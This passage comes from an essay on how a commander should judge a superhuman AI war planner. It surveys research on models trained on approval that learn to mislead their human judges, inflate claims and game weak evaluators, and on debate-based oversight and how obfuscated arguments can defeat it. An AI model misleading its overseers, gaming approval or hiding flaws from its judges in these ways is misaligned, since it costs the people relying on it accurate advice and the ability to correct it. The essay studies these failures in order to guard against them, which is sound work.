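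Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Training made its wrong arguments more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. After training, the programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed the judges' own tests and were harder to read. Looking for contradictions is one of the few checks a novice can make, and she would have found fewer of them after training and been more confident as a result. Lack of effort doesn't explain the judges' mistakes, since they spent at least as much time on the trained models' work as on the untrained models'.

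When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, the models became more correct and misled people far less often, so the fault lay in the original reward. The experiment shows that developers can produce a misleading adviser without trying to. But we can't infer from it how a trained AI planner would fare against a competent staff, because the experiment had no opponent who could object, and a general has longer to decide than the three minutes the evaluators had.

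Later work tracked how the advice turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping assistants that had information about product features that customers lacked. They trained one on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after the simulated customer had learned how the purchase turned out. Then 200 people tried the assistants. Their immediate ratings averaged 3.74 out of 5 for the assistant trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. Once buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the averages were 2.65 and 3.71, and the regret rates were 64% and 23%. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, customers' immediate ratings had no significant correlation with how well it had served them. A commander who rates an adviser at the end of a briefing is also rating it before seeing how the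 advice turns out.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, reports how often an assistant asserted that a product had the feature a customer wanted. Before training on user satisfaction, one model asserted this in 87.5% of cases where it was true and 11.8% of cases where it was false, a likelihood ratio of about 7.4. After training, the figures were 97.8% and 67.9%, a ratio of about 1.4. A customer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the product had the feature could reasonably have raised that to 88% after hearing the assertion from the earlier model, but only to 59% after hearing it from the later one. When the model had no information about the feature, it asserted that the product had it 21% of the time before training and 85% after.

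Here, unlike with the ceiling, the model's recommendation had lost most of its value as evidence before anyone argued about it. Yet the same results suggest that unwelcome advice is still useful evidence. After training, the model denied that the product had the feature in 25.8% of cases where the feature was missing and 1.2% of cases where it was present, so a denial was around 20 times as likely when the feature was missing. If a planner trained on approval tells the general that her favourite site is hopeless, she should listen, at least until its training has gone far enough to reward occasional bad news that wins her trust.

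Competition between suppliers could add to the pressure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became more successful, and real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But although the models were instructed to stay truthful, misrepresentation, disinformation or other harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour examined. The exception was one model's disinformation on social media, which fell. A reported 14% rise in deceptive marketing was small in absolute terms, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%.

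The most direct evidence comes from *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026), which found that rewarding models only for changing people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, because the reward was highest for whatever shifted beliefs most. But giving the models explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting point and a reward that took account of their methods could improve both their conduct and their persuasiveness. A persuasive adviser may therefore be honest, but the general cannot tell whether hers is from how persuasive it is.

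### When a win should lower her confidence

Suppose the general thinks there is a 70% chance that the developers rewarded plans that worked, in which case the planner picks the better site 80% of the time. She thinks there is a 30% chance that they rewarded approval, in which case its choice is no better than a coin toss. Before any debate, her confidence in its recommendation should be

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

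Suppose also that a planner trained on results wins 80% of its arguments, right or wrong, and one trained on approval wins 98%. A win then raises the probability that the developers rewarded approval from 30% to about 34%, and her confidence in the northern site falls very slightly, to just under 70%. If each exchange is a separate test of which kind of planner she has, ten wins in a row would lower her confidence to about 57%.

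The earlier argument that a win must raise her confidence at least a little assumed that a loss would lower it. Here a loss would raise it to about 79%, because planners trained on approval rarely lose. These numbers are invented, and others would give a different answer. If both kinds of planner won 98% of the time, she would learn nothing about the training from a win. But she cannot even tell whether a win should raise or lower her confidence unless she knows something about how the developers trained the planner.

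### A sound plan with another purpose

A recommendation can be bad even if the plan is likely to work, because the plan may serve an objective the general does not share. Suppose the planner's training gave great weight to low losses in the first week. The northern crossing keeps those losses low but leaves the division two days' march from the bridges it needs for the next operation. Everything the planner said about drainage and guns may be true. The staff lost because the argument was about whether the division could cross, and the planner was right about that.

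Expert witnesses have long included both advisers who were wrong and advisers who were serving someone else. Saks (2023) writes that some experts knowingly give testimony that contradicts the principles of their own field. Others believe the nonsense they offer. At a witchcraft trial in 1665, a Dr Brown of Norwich testified that the accused were witches and supported this with a scientific explanation of their victims' fits. More learning would have helped Dr Brown, but it would only make a dishonest expert more effective.

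Researchers have now seen a similar separation in models. Liang and colleagues estimated what their assistant believed from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training on user satisfaction had made it much less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about what the truth was. Developers may not be able to find such cases by looking inside the model. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on their own misleading model.

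A hidden objective is even harder to find, because the planner may report all its beliefs accurately. A record of successful crossings would not reveal it either. The general's best protection is to state her own objective and compare the options against it herself, a judgement she was never supposed to hand over. But she can compare only the options she sees. If the planner never mentions a third site that would suit her purpose better, no one in the room will argue for it.

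### From arguing well to planning well

A defender of the planner might say that this view is too suspicious. An AI that can out-argue every officer must have learned a great deal about war, and it would be odd if its plans used none of that knowledge. People who can answer every question about a subject are usually good at it, so a superhuman arguer is probably a superhuman planner too.

This is a reasonable argument for trusting the planner's competence, but it does not depend on the debate about the river. The general could have made it the day before, from what she knew about the system's abilities, and it would have supported the southern site equally well if the planner had recommended that one. It belongs in the 80% she starts with, so she cannot count it again each time the planner beats another member of her staff.

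It is uncertain how much winning should add to the 80%, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. DeepSeek v3 outdid paid persuaders at leading people to wrong answers but not at leading them to right ones, and most of us would have guessed that those were the same skill. Planning a river crossing and arguing about one are even less alike. Developers who want to show that their system plans well can test its planning.

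A planner's competence also doesn't determine its goal. A planner that understands war better will better predict which crossing would succeed, and if it also understands generals better, it will better predict which crossing a particular general would accept. If its developers rewarded acceptance, it will be more reliable than a weaker planner at proposing the crossing the general would accept, even when another crossing is more likely to succeed.

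## The view that AI advisers should argue against their equals

The general learned little from her staff's silence because her officers could not match the planner in argument. One remedy is to have a second AI of equal ability argue against the northern plan. Neither side could then win just by being cleverer, so the truth about the river would have a better chance of deciding the result.

The planner that beat the staff with 94% of its bad plans cannot do the same to its own copy, because it would then have to lose 94% of the time when its plan was good. Against an equal, it no longer wins almost every time, which is what made its earlier wins almost worthless as evidence. But if the copy with the better plan wins only half the time, the general might as well toss a coin. The proposal works only if, between equally skilled debaters, being right helps more than anything else that attracts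 the judge, such as a plan's resemblance to what she learned at staff college.

### Why a lie should lose

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this arrangement for questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Two AIs receive the same question.
2. Each AI states its answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The AIs take turns making short statements until they reach a fixed limit.
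4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
5. One AI's win counts as the other's loss, so each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

The argument for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie in this game than to refute a lie. They illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the fast passport service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening too early might have chosen wrongly, so the debate should end only when the losing side has nothing left to say that would change her mind.

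Alice and Bob never compare beaches, because each statement responds to the one before it. This keeps a debate short, since a debater with a sound case has to defend only the point under attack. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur at the board game Go, who cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can watch two professionals play and see who wins. The amateur infers skill from winning much as Goldman infers expertise from winning an argument, except that here both players are strong enough to exploit a mistake.

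The same method can reduce a huge calculation to something a judge can check. Suppose one AI predicts the state of a simulation after a million steps, and its opponent disagrees. The first AI gives the simulation's state halfway through, the opponent says which half contains the error, and they repeat this with that half. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can work out for herself. Irving and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version with perfect players, a judge capable only of quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one AI's answer without an opponent can settle only problems in NP, which is probably a much smaller class.

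They also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. A program given six random pixels of a picture identified the digit 59.4% of the time. In another version, an honest debater and a lying one took turns revealing the six pixels. The liar had to name its false digit in advance, and it could choose misleading pixels but not fake them. The program chose the honest debater's digit 88.9% of the time.

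Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train AIs. Once an AI has learned that lying loses debates, its users can ask for an answer without holding one. A general who stages a debate about one crossing is instead testing advice she may be about to follow. Most experiments since then have tested something closer to her use of debate than to training.

### A false argument whose flaw nobody can find

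A dishonest debater can exploit the way debate narrows a dispute to one point. Suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor. Its opponent knows that at least one of these assertions is false but cannot tell which. It has to pick one to attack, and if there are many ranges, it will almost certainly pick a true one and lose.

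*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater makes a flawed argument and its opponent cannot locate the flaw, and notes that the problem arose naturally in earlier experiments. It could easily arise in a debate over a campaign plan. The planner's forecast about the armoured reserve may rest on hundreds of readings of radio traffic. A critic might have good reason to doubt the forecast, perhaps because the reserve has moved faster in every earlier battle, and still be unable to say which readings are mistaken. If the general rules for the planner whenever the critic fails to find the flaw, the planner can win by making its argument long.

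Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with prover-estimator debate, which no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. One AI (the prover) breaks its claim into subclaims, and the other (the estimator) gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The two AIs repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a human can answer. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error it found and whether it named the right direction.

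Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which one. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the estimate is off by about one point. The prover gains very little, and the estimator can keep doubting the overall claim without having found the mistake.

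The proof (a July 2026 version corrects an error in the original) shows that an honest estimator can on average beat a false argument with computing effort comparable to the prover's, as long as each step has only a few subclaims. It also shows that an honest prover can win with a true argument, assuming that the prover can answer all the subclaims correctly and that its argument is stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

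A number, ρ, measures stability. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. In one of the paper's examples, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. The majority changes only if a quarter of those studies are flawed, so ρ is 4, and a 5% chance of error in each study means at most a 20% chance of error in the conclusion. A river crossing that needs ten things to go right has a ρ of 10, because any one failure would ruin it, so a 5% chance of error about each could mean a 50% chance of error about the crossing.

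Prover-estimator debate rejects arguments that are too unstable, including true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as erring on the side of safety. That is reasonable for software, because a programmer can rewrite rejected code. But the general has only two days. If she rejects the northern site, she must either use the southern one or miss her deadline, and neither is obviously the safe choice.

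### One adviser and no opponent

Most people who consult an AI hear it argue for one answer and question it themselves, with no second AI arguing the other side. Researchers call this consultancy and compare it with debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in this position. It adds that in earlier experiments many judges went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The general is slightly better off because her staff did raise objections, but they lost every exchange, so they protected her little more than having no opponents would.

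In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compared consultancy with debate using questions about science-fiction stories. The AIs could read the story and the judges could not, but a program confirmed which of the AIs' quotations were genuine. Human judges picked the right one of two answers 60% of the time without help, 78% of the time after consultancy and 88% of the time after debate. For AI judges the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a human judge's verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 after consultancy and about 7 after debate.

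The same researchers made their AIs more persuasive, for instance by generating several arguments and submitting the one another model rated most convincing. AI judges became more accurate when both debaters improved in this way, but less accurate when a consultant arguing without an opponent did. The confirmed quotations may explain much of this, because they gave an honest debater something the judge could trust. A general has little comparable evidence when advisers disagree about what thousands of fragmentary reports mean.

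*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate more widely, on nine tasks including mathematics and logic, with weaker AIs as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the researchers chose at random which answer the consultant had to defend. But where the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate had little or no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Some of the benefit of debate in the story experiment may therefore have come from debaters supplying facts that the judge lacked.

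The planner chose the northern site itself, so a consultant that has to defend the wrong answer half the time is a poor model of it. Kenton and colleagues also tested a consultant that chose its own answer, and judges found it equally convincing whether it had chosen rightly or wrongly. The argument then has a likelihood ratio of 1, although the choice may still be good evidence if the consultant is usually right. With an opponent present, judges followed slightly fewer of the right choices but were much better at rejecting the wrong ones.

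### People who changed their minds

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best recent evidence on human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion, in three turns each of at most 100 words. The study had 507 human judges in five arrangements, including 92 who read a debate and judged it alone and 80 who questioned a single consultant. The judges chose between the two statements before and after, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 each time. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

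| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence before | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| Average confidence after | 67.9 | 73.4 |

The consultant corrected about the same share of its judges as the debaters did, but it also talked a similar share out of the right answer. Among people who changed their minds, 19 of 23 moved to the true statement after a debate, compared with 16 of 34 after a consultancy. Yet the consultant's judges gained more confidence than the debate judges, so a commander who feels surer after every briefing has reason to worry.

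The 57.6% is a clear improvement on 41.3%, but tossing a coin would have scored about 50%. Among judges who began with the mistaken general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them were still wrong at the end. A general who has favoured the wrong site since she first saw the map may be in the same position. The debaters also probably knew the answers, because the topics were matters of established fact, whereas neither AI at the river knows where the enemy's reserve will be tomorrow.

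A headquarters might get more out of a debate by collecting several opinions. Carro and colleagues grouped the human judges' verdicts in threes and counted them as votes weighted by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate arrangement, letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. After a debate, judgements with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judgements, though only about a quarter were that confident. The general could ask three officers to write down their verdicts, and how sure they are, before any of them speaks.

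AI judges benefited less reliably. When the researchers gave them no starting opinion, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may have been chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A headquarters that wanted to save time by letting an AI judge the debate would have to test that model first.

There were also signs that wrong positions could be more persuasive than right ones when panels of AI judges discussed their verdicts after the debate. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The researchers had instructed some judges to hold mistaken beliefs, which may be why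 those judges kept their wrong answers. Even so, the general should be less reassured when seven identical AIs agree after a discussion than when a mixed group does.

### When a critic improves the verdict

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied judges who could see the whole problem. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, a critic that was free to agree or disagree responded to the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was right. Compared with hearing the solver alone, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models and made no clear difference in the other two. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected hardly any more of the right ones.

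The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In one of the unsuccessful combinations, judges without a critic did their own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, they did so in 16% to 31%, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but people could easily fall into the same habit.

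A superhuman critic would easily meet the first condition, since it would be far better than the general at finding faults in a plan. The second is harder to meet because she cannot work through the supply traffic herself. She can check an objection only if the critic connects it to something she or her officers can examine.

Elasky and colleagues also found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful combinations, judges who read only the opening statements agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who read the full exchange. If plans resemble programming problems in this way, a commander in a hurry loses little by stopping after one critique. In preliminary tests on the programming problems, a second independent consultant did not make up for the lack of a critic, so hearing from more advocates is probably not a substitute for hearing from a critic.

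A critic may also be useful while the planner is still being trained. Wen and colleagues had shown that training on approval can teach a model to mislead the people who judge it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate as a remedy for a similar problem with AI judges. They trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its solutions. The judge's approval kept rising even as the share of correct answers fell. When the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded more if the judge rejected the solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training on the correct answers.

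The two-point gain matters less than the fact that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Developers of a military planner have no answer key for judging when to stop training, so they need a method that does not get worse if they train too long. Debaters can still learn to exploit a judge's errors. Kenton and colleagues had to restrict the critic to prevent this, which somewhat limited how fully it could explain its objections. They suspect that debate training produces this exploitation by default.

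### A second AI at the river

The general could order a second AI to defend the southern site, or she could ask it to examine the northern plan and report what it finds, even if it finds nothing wrong. The second request seems better, because she can learn from whether the second AI objects as well as from what it says. Suppose it raises a serious objection to 60% of bad plans and 20% of good ones. If she is 80% confident in the northern site beforehand, an objection lowers her confidence to about 57%, and no objection raises it to about 89%. The planner's victory over her staff raised her confidence by only a third of a percentage point.

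An objection is most useful when the two AIs can reduce it to something an officer can check. The critic might say that the planner's estimate of enemy ammunition leaves out shells that travel by rail. The planner might reply that an air strike cut the railway bridge on Tuesday. The officer can then send a drone to photograph the bridge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a similar dispute about software, in which the judge does not have to understand the whole program because the argument has narrowed to which version of a library the system uses.

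A rival AI could also propose options that the planner leaves out. Under the original rules each AI gives its own answer, so the critic could suggest a third site and win by showing that this site suits the general's purpose better than the other two. The critic can do this only if the general has told it her purpose.

Forecasts are less suitable for debate. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the halving method for checking a long simulation works only if each step has one correct outcome. When chance is involved, a dishonest debater can describe a series of events that are each plausible but very unlikely to all happen. If the northern plan needs ten independent events and each has an 80% chance, the plan works about 11% of the time, yet the planner can defend any single step. The critic could answer with an equally plausible series that ends in disaster, but it could do that to a good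 plan too. Irving and colleagues leave this problem open. The general should therefore expect more help from a debate about where the enemy's guns are than from one about what the enemy will do next.

### Two advisers or one adviser twice

A critic is useful only if it can catch what the planner missed. Goldman calculates that a second expert who would repeat all of the first one's mistakes adds nothing. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Two copies of a planner that work from the same reports may come close to this. The second copy is likely to recommend the northern site for the same reasons as the first, good or bad.

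Goldman describes two ways in which a second expert's agreement can still count as evidence. She may reach her view by a separate route, as a second eyewitness does. Or she may listen to the first expert's reasons, think of objections that he never considered, and agree only once she has answered them. A critic in a debate is meant to do the second.

A copy of the planner may catch errors of a kind that it also makes. Elasky and colleagues found that models which solved 60% to 74% of problems scored 76% to 91% when they judged solutions. But a copy probably shares any misunderstanding that comes from the planner's training. Suppose that an independent critic objects to 60% of bad plans, and a copy objects to only 20% because it has the planner's blind spots. If both object to 20% of good plans, the copy's objections have a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.2, or 1. The ratio is also 1 when the copy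 doesn't object, so the general learns nothing from it in either case.

Requiring the opponents to be equally skilled conflicts with requiring them to be independent. Irving and colleagues warn that a debater that is too strong may tell lies its opponent cannot refute, and they suggest using the same model on both sides. Goldman's reasoning implies that the general should want models that differ as much as possible. A critic from another developer would be less likely to share the planner's mistakes, but it might also be a weaker debater. In that case, the better arguer would again win the debate.

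She could use both a copy of the planner, to match its skill, and a different model, to look for what the planner and its copy overlook. Mixed panels did better in Carro and colleagues' study, which gives this some support, although those panels judged debates rather than taking part in them. A model from a different developer would not help if both companies had trained their models on officers' approval. The two AIs might then disagree about drainage but both prefer plans that generals like.

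### Officers whose job is to object

Armed forces assigned people to argue against their plans and assessments long before they had AI. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel after Israeli military intelligence had judged war unlikely. The intelligence directorate then set up a small review unit whose officers argue against its prevailing assessments. Many armed forces also use red teams, which attack a plan as an enemy or a sceptic would.

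Human critics also struggle to be independent, since they often went to the same schools as the planners and read the same reports. If a critic has orders to disagree, everyone knows about the orders. When a review officer objects to 95% of sound assessments and 100% of unsound ones, an objection from him has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05. His colleagues are right to give little weight to the fact that he dissents, but they may also ignore his reasons, which could include a connection between two reports that nobody else had noticed. A critic can also miss a danger or fail to persuade anyone of it, and the Israeli unit still existed in October 2023, when Hamas took the country by surprise.

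An AI critic's objections could carry more weight if it were free to agree. It also has no career to damage by contradicting a general. But officers who hear from it every day may stop checking its claims, as some of the AI judges did. The general could reduce this risk by making one officer responsible for finding the evidence that would settle the critic's strongest objection before the division moves. Although the officer cannot read thousands of reports by nightfall, he can read the six that the critic names and the six that the planner names in reply.

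## The view that advisers should be judged by results, not arguments

On the fourth view, the general should ask how often each adviser's past recommendations turned out well, and give the exchange about the river little weight. An officer who reads the dozen reports may settle the critic's strongest objection, but the general would still be choosing between plans by how well their defenders' points hold up. The earlier arithmetic already relied on something like a track record, since she could have learned only from past results that the planner picks the better of two plans 80% of the time.

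### How an outsider can mark an expert's work

Goldman sees a puzzle in the idea of a novice checking an expert's track record. To find out how often the expert has been right, she seems to need the right answers, and if she had those she would hardly need the expert. His solution is that an answer only experts can judge now may later become exoteric, meaning that novices can judge it too. For example, a novice who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens when the expert said it would. Repairs work the same way, since someone who doesn't know why an air conditioner stopped can still see that it runs again afterwards.

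A success is more impressive when there were more ways to fail. Goldman mentions the doctor who picks one medicine out of tens of thousands and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon. Nobody does these things by guessing. But an adviser choosing between two river sites could pick the better one half the time by tossing a coin. The general would learn more by giving the planner an open problem, such as getting a division's fuel over three damaged bridges by Thursday, and seeing whether the fuel arrives.

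She also needs a fairly long record. Suppose she wants to know whether the planner picks the better of two plans 80% of the time or only 50%. Each correct pick has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, in favour of the better planner, and each mistake has a ratio of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Eight correct picks out of ten therefore give

1.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 6.9

which would raise her confidence from 50% to about 87%. That is far more than she could learn from watching it win arguments. But if the question is whether the planner is right 80% or 70% of the time, the same ten results have a ratio of only about 1.3. Even eighty correct picks out of a hundred would have a ratio of about 13, and no general crosses a hundred rivers.

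A juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up an expert witness's track record. But Goldman thinks a few experts with proven records can help, because novices can reasonably trust the people those experts train or recommend. This works less well for software. If the supplier replaces the planner every few months, the successes may have come from an earlier version, and the general would have to trust that the new version's judgement is as good.

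### Whether reading a record takes expertise

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that people use Goldman's criteria but denies that novices can use them well enough to tell whom to trust. Like Grundmann, he has little faith in argument, and he thinks that interpreting track records also takes expertise.

His example is a car mechanic. If your new brake pads work, the mechanic can evidently fit brake pads, but you still don't know whether the old ones needed replacing. Asking how often your friends' mechanics replace theirs won't settle it, since your friends may drive differently. A proper test would assign many drivers to mechanics at random. The general has the same difficulty after a successful crossing in the north. Nobody crossed in the south, so she doesn't know whether her staff were wrong.

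Experts can also disagree about what counts as success. Levy points to the 2008 recession, which one study linked to at least 10,000 extra suicides and another to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths. Other research found that total mortality tends to fall in recessions. If specialists cannot agree on how many people died, a novice is unlikely to be able to judge their predictions. Military results can be disputed in the same way. A division might take the far bank of a river with 400 casualties, and the planner's supplier would call that a success while the staff said a slower crossing would have led to 100. Someone also has to decide whether a planner's record on desert roads is relevant to crossing a river in spring.

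Levy concludes that the criteria mostly help people extend trust they already have. People who trust an institution will trust its members, whether it is a university or a crank institute. A general who relies on the planner's record likewise relies on whoever ran the trials and wrote up the scores.

This objection is strong against a lone listener but weaker against an army, because an army can run the experiment that the driver cannot. It could assign 200 planning problems at random to the AI planner or to human staffs and fix the scoring rule before anyone starts. People might still dispute the rule, but much of that dispute would be about how many casualties an objective is worth, which is for commanders to decide anyway. The results may still not be relevant to a future war, because the problems can represent only the kinds of war that somebody thought to include.

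Levy would rather improve the conditions in which people trust than teach them to choose experts. He compares this to the problem growing societies faced when buyers and sellers no longer knew each other. Governments, trade associations and stock exchanges found ways to vouch for goods and credit, and he wants similar arrangements to make the signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability. For a military planner, this might mean a testing office that answers to neither the supplier nor the headquarters using the system.

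Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, gives a clearer idea of what such an office would have to achieve. He argues that outsiders can be justified in trusting experts if the experts would have dealt with any objection worth addressing, if a good enough objection would have changed their minds, and if news of the change would have got out. He does not base this trust on seeing experts answer objections, because outsiders cannot tell good replies from obfuscation.

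The third condition looks doubtful in an army. If the planner misjudged a crossing for another division last month, the details may be in a classified file, and the supplier has no commercial reason to publicize them. Levy limits the condition to large matters. He would not expect to have heard if scientists had slightly revised their estimate of how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles. By the same reasoning, the general could assume she would have heard if the planner had lost a whole division, but not if it tends to be wrong about soft ground. Levy's proposal is still good, but it moves the hard work to the testing office, and she would not notice if the office did it badly.

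### Whether people follow the record

An adviser's good record helps only if people change their behaviour because of it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports four experiments on this. Participants answered 30 questions, mainly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

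In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser that had always been right changed 95% of minds, the one that had been right half the time changed 80%, and the one that had always been wrong changed 61%. In the second experiment, participants did not learn the correct answers, and the adviser that had been wrong four times in a row changed 89% of minds, about as many as the one that had always been right (90%) and the one that had been right half the time (88%).

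For the third experiment, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. The last question was now the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always arguing for a wrong answer. Among those who held a conversation with it, the following shares gave in:

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
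|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The gap between 38% and 48% could be chance, but the gap between 67% and 21% is too large for that. Feedback taught the students which advisers to rely on, but it also made them easier to mislead when a reliable adviser was wrong, since all of the 67% abandoned a correct answer.

Other students in this experiment saw only a one-line message stating the adviser's answer. Of these students, 17% changed their minds, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation, and every change was a mistake. This gives some support to a general who would rather see a recommendation and a track record than hear the argument.

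The fourth experiment compared an AI adviser with human ones. In the first conversation, before it had any record, the AI changed 83% of minds when it disagreed, while the human advisers changed 50%. By the last conversation, an AI that had always been right changed 90% of minds, and one that had been right half the time changed 55%. The researchers conclude that people's trust in AI advisers starts high and falls when they see failures. If officers are similar, the planner's first few recommendations are the dangerous ones, because the general would trust it before it had shown that it was reliable.

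The arguments gave participants little help in telling truth from falsehood. In conversations where the adviser's record could not have skewed the comparison, the AI changed people's minds 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% of the time when it argued for a falsehood, a likelihood ratio of about 1.14. The gap was about one percentage point among people who had been 50% confident in their own answer and 17 points among those who had been 90% confident. An unsure general would therefore have to rely almost entirely on the adviser's record.

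Nobody paid the participants for being right, and they had only five short conversations in one sitting. A general has much more at stake and would presumably try harder, but she would also get much worse feedback. The participants learned the correct answer at once and with certainty, whereas a crossing might fail because of the plan, a late bridging unit or fog.

### Scoring plans without hearing from their defenders

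Exercises can supply some of the feedback that war does not. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three short experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). They compared AI planning tools with human staff on speed and quality of output, so a tool could not improve its score by defending its plan well.

In DASH-2, human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). A general on the programme said not all of the AI's plans were completely viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and Breaking Defense notes that these are harder for people to catch.

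The Air Force's own account was more favorable. Henley (2025), in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that the software matched weapons to targets about as accurately as people did. Both accounts can be true, since human planners make mistakes too. Two of the suppliers each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. At 70%, an officer would have to find the 90 invalid recommendations in a batch of 300.

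DASH-3 required fuller plans. The tools factored in risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, and produced plans in under a minute. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's plans were 97% viable and tactically valid. Human planners typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard. The result is impressive, but it compares the best machine with typical people. One officer who took part called some of the output "about 80% solutions" that the staff could build on.

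This was the Nellis trial. Richards and Arrington note that the supplier had cleaned up the data beforehand and that the trial was a two-week sprint, not a full deployment. In a real headquarters, somebody would have to clean up the data while the information kept changing. Richards and Arrington explain that "viable" essentially means a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the forces available. A viable plan can still fail because the enemy does something unexpected. The 80% in the earlier arithmetic was the chance that the planner had picked the better of two plans, so the 97% cannot replace it.

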